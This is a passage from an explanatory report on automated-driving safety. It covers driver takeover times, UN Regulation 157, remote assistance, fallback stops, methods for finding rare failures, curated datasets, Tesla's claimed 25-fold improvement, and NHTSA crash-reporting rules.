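| Software confirms the problem over several frames | 0.5 s (assumed) | 6 m (18 ft) | 15 m (48 ft) |
| Driver takes over, average in experiments | 2.72 s | 30 m (100 ft) | 79 m (259 ft) |
| Remote adviser answers a simple question | 5 s (assumed) | 56 m (183 ft) | 145 m (477 ft) |
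| Remote adviser works out a complex scene | 20 s (assumed) | 224 m (733 ft) | 581 m (1,907 ft) |
| Level 3 system waits for the driver before stopping by itself | At least 10 s | 112 m (367 ft) | 291 m (953 ft) |
| Car brakes to a halt at 4 m/s² | 2.8 s or 7.3 s | 16 m (51 ft) | 106 m (346 ft) |

A car traveling at 65 mph needs 85 m (279 ft) to stop on a dry road, and without braking it would reach an obstacle at that distance in 2.9 seconds.

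### Turning doubt into a trigger

A detector's own confidence score is a poor guide, as the example of the overturned trailer showed. A common alternative is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

If M networks give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is their average, their disagreement is

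I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

Suppose five networks classify a shape as either a stopped car or a bridge. Three assign a 95% probability to "car", and two assign 95% to "bridge". The average probability of "car" is 59%, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits. Each network's own entropy is 0.29 bits, and the difference of 0.69 bits measures their disagreement. If all five had assigned 59% to "car", the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. Disagreement suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer, while uncertainty shared by all five networks suggests that the image is unclear.

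The method fails when every network makes the same mistake. Networks trained on the same data may all confidently label the trailer "truck". Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases, and he thinks the problem of knowing when to ask for help is far from solved.

### Slowing down first

Koopman observes that drivers who sense that something is wrong reduce their exposure to risk, which gives them more time. Software can do the same. Suppose a car at 65 mph requests a takeover, and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² after 2.72 seconds. If the car holds its speed until then, it travels 149 m (490 ft) between the request and the stop. If it instead brakes gently at 2 m/s² while it waits, the driver takes over at 53 mph (85 km/h) and the total distance falls to 118 m (387 ft).

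As with a possible lane closure, evidence too weak to justify emergency braking can still justify slowing down.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers measure takeover time from the warning, or from the critical event if there is no warning, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

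Some participants had nothing else to do, while others read, watched films or typed. Comparing conditions within the same study gives the clearest evidence of what slows drivers down:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 s | +39 m (129 ft) |
| Handheld device rather than none | +1.33 s | +39 m (127 ft) |
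| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s | +35 m (113 ft) |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s | +8 m (28 ft) |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s | −29 m (95 ft) |
| Audible rather than purely visual warning | −1.41 s | −41 m (134 ft) |

The results for closed eyes and audible warnings each come from five or fewer studies. The audible-warning result is still relevant to Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its alert for degraded cameras.

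Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so the 2.72-second average response time partly reflects how long they chose to wait. The average rose from 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios to 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, participants took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

A system has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in a later lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individuals may have taken much longer than the averages suggest. Response times have a long upper tail. If individual times followed a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds and an assumed standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, one driver in 20 would need at least 5 seconds and one in 100 at least 6.6. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 m (475 ft) and 193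 m (633 ft) in those times.

Martens and Zhang add that the analysis covers the speed of takeovers, not their quality. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still steer the wrong way. In a 2015 review cited in the meta-analysis, Radlmayr and Bengler found that drivers with more time responded later but handled the situation better. They judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the driver in the Xiaomi crash in Anhui had far less.

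### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes such a system as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

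The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The system must intensify its warning within 4 seconds, and if the driver does not respond, it may begin a minimal risk maneuver after 10 seconds at the earliest. Until then it must keep driving, though it may slow down. After a severe failure, it may begin the maneuver immediately. Ten seconds is well above nearly all the average takeover times in the meta-analysis.

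But the driver doesn't always get ten seconds before reaching the hazard. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system has to make its request early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. Waiting ten seconds and then braking at 4 m/s² takes 396 m (1,300 ft) at 65 mph and 524 m (1,719 ft) at 130 km/h. For an unplanned event, the system only has to make the request "upon detection". The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. If the sensors recognize a fallen load 150 m (492 ft) ahead, a car at 65 mph reaches it in 5.2 seconds.

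The regulation therefore does not rely on the driver to avoid a collision. The system must be able to stop from its maximum operating speed behind a stationary vehicle or at a blocked lane. Manufacturers must base the declared top speed on how far ahead the sensors can reliably recognize a target, and the system must lower its speed limit when conditions shorten that range. If avoiding a collision would require braking at 5 m/s² or more, the system must perform an emergency maneuver. Because Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, it could rely on the driver to respond to stationary vehicles when traveling at high speed.

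The rules also require the system to detect at least two signs within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Without them, it warns the driver and requests a takeover at most 15 seconds later. A driver who falls asleep could travel for up to 55 seconds before a minimal risk maneuver begins, which is 1.6 km (1 mile) at 65 mph. These checks show that a driver is awake, but some drivers watch the road and still fail to act. When the system requests a takeover, it must also switch off films and other distractions on the car's own screens, but the driver can still use a handheld phone, which has one of the largest effects in the meta-analysis.

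In January 2026, a UN working party took up a proposal to amend Regulation 157 and ten other regulations as part of its work on adapting older rules to automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The site also lists a fourth supplement to the current version of Regulation 157, which it marks as adopted.

### Asking a person elsewhere

Koopman thinks safety in edge cases depends heavily on remote assistance, which driverless companies present as occasional advice. He argues that developers use people to supply the common sense the software lacks. For that to work, the vehicle has to detect when it needs help, and the adviser has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and rarely make mistakes. The software may be unable to correct an adviser who wrongly says a traffic light is green.

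Koopman overstates his case when he says that every incident in the news results from a failure to meet one of these conditions. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica had no time to consult anyone. His argument is stronger for closed roads, unclear signals and emergency scenes, where a car can usually slow down or stop before asking for help. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026), he says that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together.

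In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The table combines their letters with figures they later gave his office. The last column uses the longest delay listed.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph (3 km/h) | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | 7 m (24 ft) |
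| Tesla | Advise, change the path; as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not disclosed | |
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed | |
| Zoox | Advise, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | 10 m (32 ft) |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a maneuver | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 15 m (48 ft) |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | 9 m (29 ft) |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms | 6 m (19 ft) |

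*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats communication delays as a serious risk and criticizes Waymo for using staff in the Philippines. At 65 mph, the extra 0.1 seconds each way means the car travels about 6 m (19 ft) farther. That matters for someone steering remotely, but much less for someone giving advice, because they take far longer than that to think. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", while Koopman expects a complex scene to take tens of seconds or more.

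Remote assistance therefore can't help when a hazard is 2.9 seconds away. Waymo's letter to Markey says remote assistance isn't designed for real-time collision avoidance, which remains the vehicle's job. An adviser can help a car choose a way around a closure before reaching it, or help it leave after it has stopped.

The companies say their vehicles will reject unsafe advice. Markey's office casts doubt on this, citing an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. A vehicle can reject a path that runs into an object it detects, but a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself is harder to reject.

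Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could answer at most one request per 2.8 miles (4.6 km) driven. The true rate could be far lower, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argues that the number of requests is not very informative, because its software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. Waymo also withheld the share of answers that changed what the car did, which would be a more useful measure.

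Average staffing is also a poor guide to emergencies. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would need about 7 minutes to reach the last one. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars can treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had caused delays.

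### Shoulder, exit or live lane

A Level 4 vehicle that gets no useful answer needs to reach a safer place by itself. In the calculation below, the vehicle starts at 65 mph in the middle lane of three. It signals for three seconds before each lane change, accelerates sideways at a gentle 1 m/s², and brakes at 4 m/s².

| Where the vehicle stops | Time | Distance | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
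| Live lane | 7 s | 106 m (346 ft) | Traffic approaches from behind at full speed |
| Shoulder | 21 s | 503 m (1,652 ft) | Traffic passes close by; the shoulder may be narrow or blocked |
| Exit 1 mile (1.6 km) ahead | 55 s to reach the exit | 1,609 m (5,280 ft) | The vehicle has to keep driving with the problem |

Stopping in the live lane is quickest and requires the least from the sensors, so it may be the only option after a severe failure. But if the lane carries 1,800 cars an hour, 300 drivers have to avoid the stopped vehicle in ten minutes. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of a crash is about 3%. On a 25 mph street, a car can stop in its lane within 16 m, or move over one lane and stop within 92 m (302 ft).

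Under Regulation 157, the system should stop in the place that reduces risk most in the circumstances. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this maneuver. Even if its rear sensors detect no approaching vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond their range, possibly traveling 30 km/h (19 mph) above the speed limit in a normal lane.

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that if nobody answered a request, Aurora's trucks would perform a safe maneuver "such as pulling safely off the freeway". Waymo also says that its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection. If one stops in the lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph. Moving 15 m (49 ft) at that speed takes 17 seconds, during which a car approaching at 65 mph covers 488 m (1,600 ft). As of February 2026,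 Waymo had used this type of prompt only in training.

Most of the evidence on stranded vehicles comes from city streets, where the vehicles have blocked fire stations, an ambulance and dark intersections. These cases show that stopping can fail as a fallback, but not how often it fails on freeways.

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. On October 2, 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 ft (6 m) underneath it.

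### Trouble the system does not notice

Takeover requests, remote assistance and minimal risk maneuvers usually begin only after the system has detected a problem. If a system detects 60% of its serious errors in time, and its fallback works in 95% of those cases, it handles 57% of its serious errors. A perfect fallback would raise that only to 60%, while detecting 90% of the errors with the original fallback would raise it to about 86%.

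The Ford in Philadelphia did not warn its driver in time, and neither did the Teslas in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Waymo's agents respond to requests from its cars but do not monitor them continuously. If a car mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one, it can enter at full speed without requesting help.

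## How developers find and measure rare failures

When a car doesn't detect its own mistake, its developer has to find it some other way. The developer also has to estimate how many failures nobody has found yet. A simple calculation shows how many miles of driving that estimate requires.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate is p per mile and crashes are independent, the chance of such a record is about exp(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence, is

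p ≈ 3/n.

The US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles (439 million km) without a death to show that it beats that rate. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles.

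A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's does, would need 68 weeks to complete the required 273 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to 431 million miles, because the upper bound on the death rate after one death in n miles is 4.74/n. On interstates, where the death rate is about half the average, a fleet would need to drive roughly twice as far. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. If the developer updates the software every few weeks, the older miles count only to the extent that the new version drives like the old one.

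### Ten hazards or ten thousand

Less serious failures are more frequent, so a developer can measure their overall rate sooner. But the overall rate doesn't show how many kinds of failure there are. Compare two imaginary worlds in which a system fails at every hazard until its developer has seen that type once and fixed it:

| | 10 hazard types | 10,000 hazard types |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with one type | 100,000 miles (161,000 km) | 100 million miles (161 million km) |
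| Average distance between hazards of any type | 10,000 miles (16,000 km) | 10,000 miles (16,000 km) |
| Hazards met in a million miles of testing | 100 | 100 |
| Share of types found | Over 99.99% | 1% |
| Average distance between failures after fixing every type found | About 220 million miles (354 million km) | 10,100 miles (16,300 km) |

The system starts with the same failure rate in both worlds. After a million miles, the developer in the first world has fixed nearly all the problems, while the developer in the second has fixed about 100 and cut the failure rate by 1%. Even after 100 million miles, the second developer would have found only 63% of the 10,000 failure types, and with those fixed, the system would still fail about every 27,000 miles (43,000 km).

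Developers can tell from their own records which world they are closer to. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking codes during the Second World War. If a fleet has recorded N surprises, and N₁ types have turned up exactly once, the probability that the next surprise will be of a new type is about

N₁/N.

The estimate is right in both worlds. In the first, each type appears about ten times in a million miles, so almost none appears just once, and the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 99 of the 100 surprises are the only one of their type, so the estimate is 99%.

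The estimate depends on how analysts define a type. If they group a mattress, a ladder and a strip of tyre as "debris", N₁ shrinks and the tail seems shorter, although a fix for mattresses may not work for tyre strips. The estimate also covers only surprises that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how dangerous the unseen types are.

### Why rare scenes are hard to learn from

Finding a rare scene is only part of the problem, because a neural network may learn little from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why. During training, software takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would alter its error, and averages the results to decide how to adjust the network. If only a share ρ of the examples is safety-critical and the rest add nothing but noise, the variance of that average is at least

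1/ρ

times what it would be if the software used only the critical examples. When one example in a million is critical, the variance is a million times larger. Put more simply, 999 out of every 1,000 random batches of 1,000 images would contain no critical image at all.

Standard methods for unbalanced data give rare classes extra weight. According to Liu and Feng, these methods cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while ratios in driving often exceed a million to 1. The imbalance gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it produces fewer failures to learn from. In an earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) say that training on crashes alone would not be enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn what a successful response looks like.

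The factor of a million assumes that ordinary driving contributes nothing on average to learning about critical scenes. But seeing thousands of cars parked at the kerb probably helps a network recognize one stopped in a freeway lane. Liu and Feng acknowledge that they chose this strong assumption to simplify the mathematics. Their conclusion that developers should select the rare scenes and train on them more heavily doesn't depend on the exact factor.

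### Searching fleet recordings

A fleet records far more video than people can watch, so developers search it with software. In *SearchAD* (2026), Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, tested how well such searches work. They combined 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets and had people check every image for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer, open car doors and temporarily invalid road markings.

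Annotators spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total. The 30 rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

The search software converts each image and query into lists of numbers and ranks the images by how closely they match the query. The best method reached a mean average precision of 14.3% for text queries and 8.3% for queries made up of five sample images. It did best on unusual vehicles (17.2%) and worst on signs (4.1%). Some errors were understandable, such as returning dirty windshields in a search for fog and medical vehicles in a search for medical staff.

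On a related measure, the best method scored 17.9%. For a class that appears in 100 test images, a score like that means the top 100 results contain about 18 of them. A random selection of 100 from the roughly 79,000 test images would contain 0.13 on average, so the search saves developers a lot of work when they want training examples. But it misses most of the relevant images, so they can't use it to count how often something occurs.

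Distant debris is probably harder still. The best method shrinks each image to at most 1,024 pixels across, which would leave the half-metre box at 85 m (279 ft) about 6 pixels wide.

Developers can look for moments when the software would have acted differently from the human driver. Tesla calls this shadow mode, though Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of how it works. The comparison can reveal a failure that nobody thought to search for, but it also flags harmless differences in driving style.

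### Mobileye's automated search for failures

A text search finds only what someone thought to search for. Mobileye has built a tool called Meteor that is meant to generate the search queries itself. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a company blog post by Mobileye's technology chief and its founder, describes the idea.

Meteor starts with the current driving model's mistakes and uses a vision-language model to propose a cause. In one example, the proposed cause was that the driving model fails to detect people unless their head, torso and legs are all visible. To test this, Meteor searched an index of millions of hours of driving for descriptions such as "torso visible, no legs". If the driving model does significantly worse than average on the retrieved clips, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and adds similar clips to the training data.

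Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the goal as

min over θ of max over s of E[loss of model θ on variations of scenario s].

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all driving, so a very rare scenario, such as a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, has little effect on training even if the model fails at it every time. One proposed method instead finds the scenario where the model performs worst on average and trains the model to improve on it. Averaging over many variations of each scenario keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating the training.

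They also argue that adding more data without selecting it is too slow. In large networks, loss tends to fall in proportion to n^−α, where n is the number of examples and α is small. With α = 0.1, cutting the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. They trace the small exponent to the long tail itself. If the i-th most common scene type has a frequency proportional to i^−β, their result is

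α = (β − 1)/2β,

which equals 0.1 when β is 1.25. This is a good argument for selecting data, but the 10⁴⁰ is not a forecast for any real developer. Loss is not a crash rate, and developers already select rare scenes.

When real examples run out, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial ones. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a model that gave too little weight to small, low objects that were far away or blended into the road, a failure that matters at highway speed. Genario then varied the objects' shape and position, the light and the weather.

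Neither post reports how many types of failure Meteor has found, how many of its hypotheses were wrong, or how much the driving model improved. The method starts with known mistakes on training data, so it has no mistake to investigate when both the labels and the model miss a hazard.

By design, Meteor ignores failures it can't reproduce. In the world of 10,000 hazard types, nearly every surprise in the first million miles occurs only once, so this approach needs a very large fleet. Mobileye says more than 8 million vehicles send it data every day. If each drives 10,000 miles (16,000 km) a year, the fleet will meet a once-per-100-million-mile hazard about 800 times a year. That would be more than enough, provided the uploads include usable images of the hazard.

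### Simulation and its realism gap

In simulation, a developer can repeat a rare scene thousands of times without endangering anyone. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that developers can't hope to prove a driving system correct, because nobody can fully define "correct". A car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, for example. The paper instead measures safety on a continuous scale, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, and estimates the probability that it falls below a threshold γ in normal traffic:

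p = P(f(X) < γ).

Here X stands for the traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles, and f(X) is the safety measure.

Random simulated traffic is rarely dangerous, so developers often use importance sampling, which means making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting the results for that change. If one simulated trip in a million ends in a crash, a developer would need about 100 million trips to observe 100 crashes. If the events that cause the crash are made 1,000 times as common, 100,000 trips are enough, and each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. Liu and Feng caution that the correction becomes unreliable when a scene has many variables. Many methods therefore handle only short scenes with a few moving vehicles.

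The estimate's accuracy also depends on how well the simulator models normal traffic. If real drivers swerve around stopped cars at the last moment ten times as often as simulated ones do, the simulator will underestimate the rate of resulting crashes by a factor of ten. Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias.

Simulated roads can also differ from real ones. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ozone* that public traffic recordings seldom come with a matching map, so each research group builds its own, and differences between those maps can change the results for the same site. Anyone who simulates a crash from a report also has to fill in the movements, because crash reports list facts about a crash but don't record continuous motion.

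A simulator that gives the planner the true position of every object, as the ROADWork tests did, can't reveal a missed detection. If the simulator generates camera images instead, they need realistic glare, dirt and sensor noise. Otherwise, the software may fail because of artificial flaws in the images and pass where images from a real camera would cause it to fail. Simulation is therefore more reliable for comparing two software versions on the same scene than for predicting how often either will crash.

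### Curated datasets of difficult scenes

Researchers outside the companies usually rely on collections of difficult scenes that a developer has already selected. Waymo published one, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Motional, another robotaxi developer, built the nuReasoning collection with the University of California, Los Angeles. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team selected the clips, and *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) gives the size of the source material.

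| | Waymo end-to-end dataset | nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,021 clips of 20 seconds | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds |
| Sensor data | Eight cameras | Cameras and lidar, with maps |
| Automatic selection | Rules and a language model look for scenes in 11 categories | A vision-language model rates difficulty from 1 to 10 and keeps clips rated 5 or higher |
| Human review | Kept about 30% | Kept about 82% |
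| Share of driving selected | 0.03% of miles, in a sample of the logs | About 1% of 10,000 hours |

Waymo's rules for picking out difficult scenes cover debris that could damage the car, animals on the road, and closures that change the route, among other things. In a check on 6.4 million miles (10.3 million km) of driving, the rules picked out 6,888 miles (11,085 km), and human reviewers then removed most of those. The miles that remained were 0.03% of the total, which is rare but not extremely so. Someone who drives 12,000 miles (19,000 km) a year would cover about 4 miles (6 km) of such driving. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers could remove ordinary scenes but couldn't restore difficult ones that the rules had missed.

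Huang and colleagues kept a clip only if something unusual made the vehicle brake, change lanes or otherwise change its behaviour. This excludes many scenes that merely look odd. It may also exclude some of the most instructive scenes, in which the driver should have reacted to a hazard but didn't notice it.

### How the datasets score a planner

For Waymo's dataset, experts rated three possible five-second paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A planner's path gets the rating of a nearby rated path if it stays within set limits and a lower score if it doesn't, with a minimum score of 4 in either case. At normal driving speeds, the sideways limit is 1 m (3 ft) after three seconds and 1.8 m (6 ft) after five.

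The published systems that Xu and colleagues discuss scored between 7.54 and 7.99. These averages are hard to interpret because a score of 7.99 could mean that nearly every path was good, or that two-thirds were perfect and one-third got the minimum. The limits are also loose for close calls, since a path that passes 0.9 m (3 ft) closer to a pedestrian than the top-rated one can get the same score. Even so, the ratings are better than measuring the distance from the path a human driver took, because a scene often has more than one safe path. One system in Waymo's competition was among the closest to the human path but had one of the lower expert-based scores.

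On nuReasoning, a planner trained only to copy driving paths scored 65.0 out of 100. Also training it on explanations of the scenes, including what would happen if the car acted differently, raised the score to 73.1. Before penalties for collisions or leaving the road, half of the score depends on how closely the path resembles the human driver's. A planner with the same design trained on a more ordinary dataset scored 52.6, although differences in sensors may explain part of that gap.

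A version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path did no better and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car would travel 50 m (163 ft) in 1.7 seconds and 6 m (19 ft) in 0.2 seconds. In both datasets, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the scores don't show whether a planner could recover from its own mistakes.

### Why these scores are not failure rates

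The number of failures per mile depends on how often a car meets each type of scene as well as how often it fails there:

failures per mile = Σ (encounters with type s per mile) × (probability of failure in type s).

A curated dataset can help estimate how often a system fails in a given type of scene, but it is little help in estimating how often that type occurs on the road, because the dataset's makers chose how many scenes of each type to include. That choice can even reverse a comparison. In an invented example, half the test scenes involve debris and half involve another car cutting in. On the road, the car meets debris once per 100,000 miles (161,000 km) and a cut-in once per 100 miles (161 km).

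| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in debris scenes | 10% | 2% |
| Fails in cut-in scenes | 1% | 3% |
| Fails in the curated set | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Average distance between failures on the road | 9,900 miles (15,900 km) | 3,300 miles (5,400 km) |

System B looks more than twice as good in the test but fails three times as often on the road. (It might still cause less harm, if failures with debris are much worse.)

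A developer that knew how often each type of rare scene occurs could reweight the results from a curated test set. But reweighting wouldn't correct for curators' tendency to choose the hardest examples within a type, or account for types they never found. The same limits apply to road-anomaly benchmarks. Embacher and colleagues report that rare classes appear far more often in CODA, one such benchmark, than in ordinary driving. Huang and colleagues also state that nuReasoning does not represent everyday driving.

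### The Dongchedi highway test

Testers can also stage the same hazards for many cars on a real road. In July 2025, the Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi published a test of 36 cars with Level 2 assistance on a closed stretch of highway. The six highway scenarios included a vehicle ahead that swerved to reveal a stopped car, a construction site, a crash scene at night and a model wild boar crossing the road. No car passed all six. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five each.

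Huawei's alliance of carmakers declined to comment on what it dismissed as a "so-called test". Critics also objected that speeds, gaps and the movements of other vehicles varied from run to run. If the vehicle ahead swerves slightly later for one car than for another, the first car may fail for that reason alone. In the earlier stopping example, recognizing an obstacle 5 m (16 ft) too late led to a collision at 17 mph (28 km/h).

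Six scenarios are also too few to rank individual cars. Five passes out of six are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. Even a gap of five passes to one would occur by chance about 8% of the time between equally good cars. The test gives stronger evidence about the group. None of the 36 cars handled all six plausible highway hazards, so supervising drivers can't count on these systems in such scenes, though the test doesn't measure how often drivers meet them.

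### Miles per intervention

Developers often count interventions, the occasions when a person takes over from the system, to get a rate from ordinary driving without waiting for crashes. Liu and Feng's preprint cites a rate of about one intervention per 50,000 miles (80,000 km) for test vehicles in California in 2021, which is roughly 1,800 times the US death rate per mile.

Drivers decide when to intervene. A cautious driver takes over early, often when the system would have coped, while a distracted driver may not take over even when the car is about to crash. A system's intervention rate can therefore improve because its drivers have become less attentive. Many companies count only "critical" or "safety-related" interventions, which excludes takeovers for a missed exit but requires someone to judge what would have happened without the takeover.

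### Tesla's 25-fold claim

On November 21, 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving to a limited group of customers. It announced "25x better handling of safety critical cases", and in the release notes it credited a new vision network with "improving the critical intervention rate by 25x". Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) quotes both statements. Neither statement includes a baseline, the mix of roads or a definition of "critical".

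The two wordings could describe different measurements. "Handling of safety critical cases" might refer to a collection of difficult scenes, which can't yield a rate per mile. An "intervention rate" suggests miles driven with a person ready to take over. Wide release was still weeks away, so the figure probably came from Tesla's own testing rather than customers' driving.

The baseline matters because version 14 had several releases, and the improvement would look larger against the first than against the last. The amount of testing matters too. Suppose the old version needed one critical intervention every 2,000 miles (3,200 km), and testers drove the new one for 100,000 miles. They would expect 50 interventions at the old rate. If they recorded only two, the estimated improvement would be 25-fold, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 7-fold to 200-fold.

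A change in the mix of roads can improve a system's average intervention rate even if the software stays the same. For example, a system might need a critical intervention every 1,000 miles (1,600 km) in cities and every 25,000 miles (40,000 km) on highways. If city driving falls from half of the test miles to a tenth, the average rate improves almost fourfold. Testing an old version only in cities and an equally capable new one only on highways would show a 25-fold improvement.

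An average can also hide a failure that hasn't improved. If stopped vehicles on highways caused 4% of the old version's critical interventions, Tesla could report a 25-fold improvement by eliminating only the other 96%.

The release notes list better detection of debris, small animals and chains, and better avoidance of deep standing water, all of which would be useful at highway speed. They also list less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving modes. Less attentive drivers may intervene less often, so if Tesla later measures interventions among customers, the rate could look better even though the cars are less safe. Crash rates of deployed fleets would not depend on drivers' decisions to intervene in the same way, but measuring them takes many more miles.

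## What incident reports, recalls and safety cases record

In the United States, companies must report many crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but they don't have to report miles driven, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Failures that end without a crash appear in other records, if at all. Developers also write safety cases, which argue before a vehicle goes into service that it will be safe.

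### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the manufacturers and operators it names to file crash reports. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

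| Result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

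A car can be "involved" without touching anything. If its phantom braking contributes to a collision between two vehicles behind it, that counts.

The 2025 amendment narrowed the reporting requirements. It removed the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes and the requirement to report Level 2 crashes just because they ended in a tow. A Level 2 car that hits a freeway barrier and needs towing may now go unreported if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline was not worth the burden because the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA asks in the same request to continue the amended reporting for three more years. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a separate plan to make the reporting permanent through a regulation.

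The reports have other gaps, which NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. A carmaker whose cars transmit more data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer. Companies can also ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Researchers need these items most to determine whether the software failed to detect a hazard or misinterpreted it.

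### Recall filings

Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle safety regulations, a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a report describing the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. An NHTSA investigation may prompt the filing.

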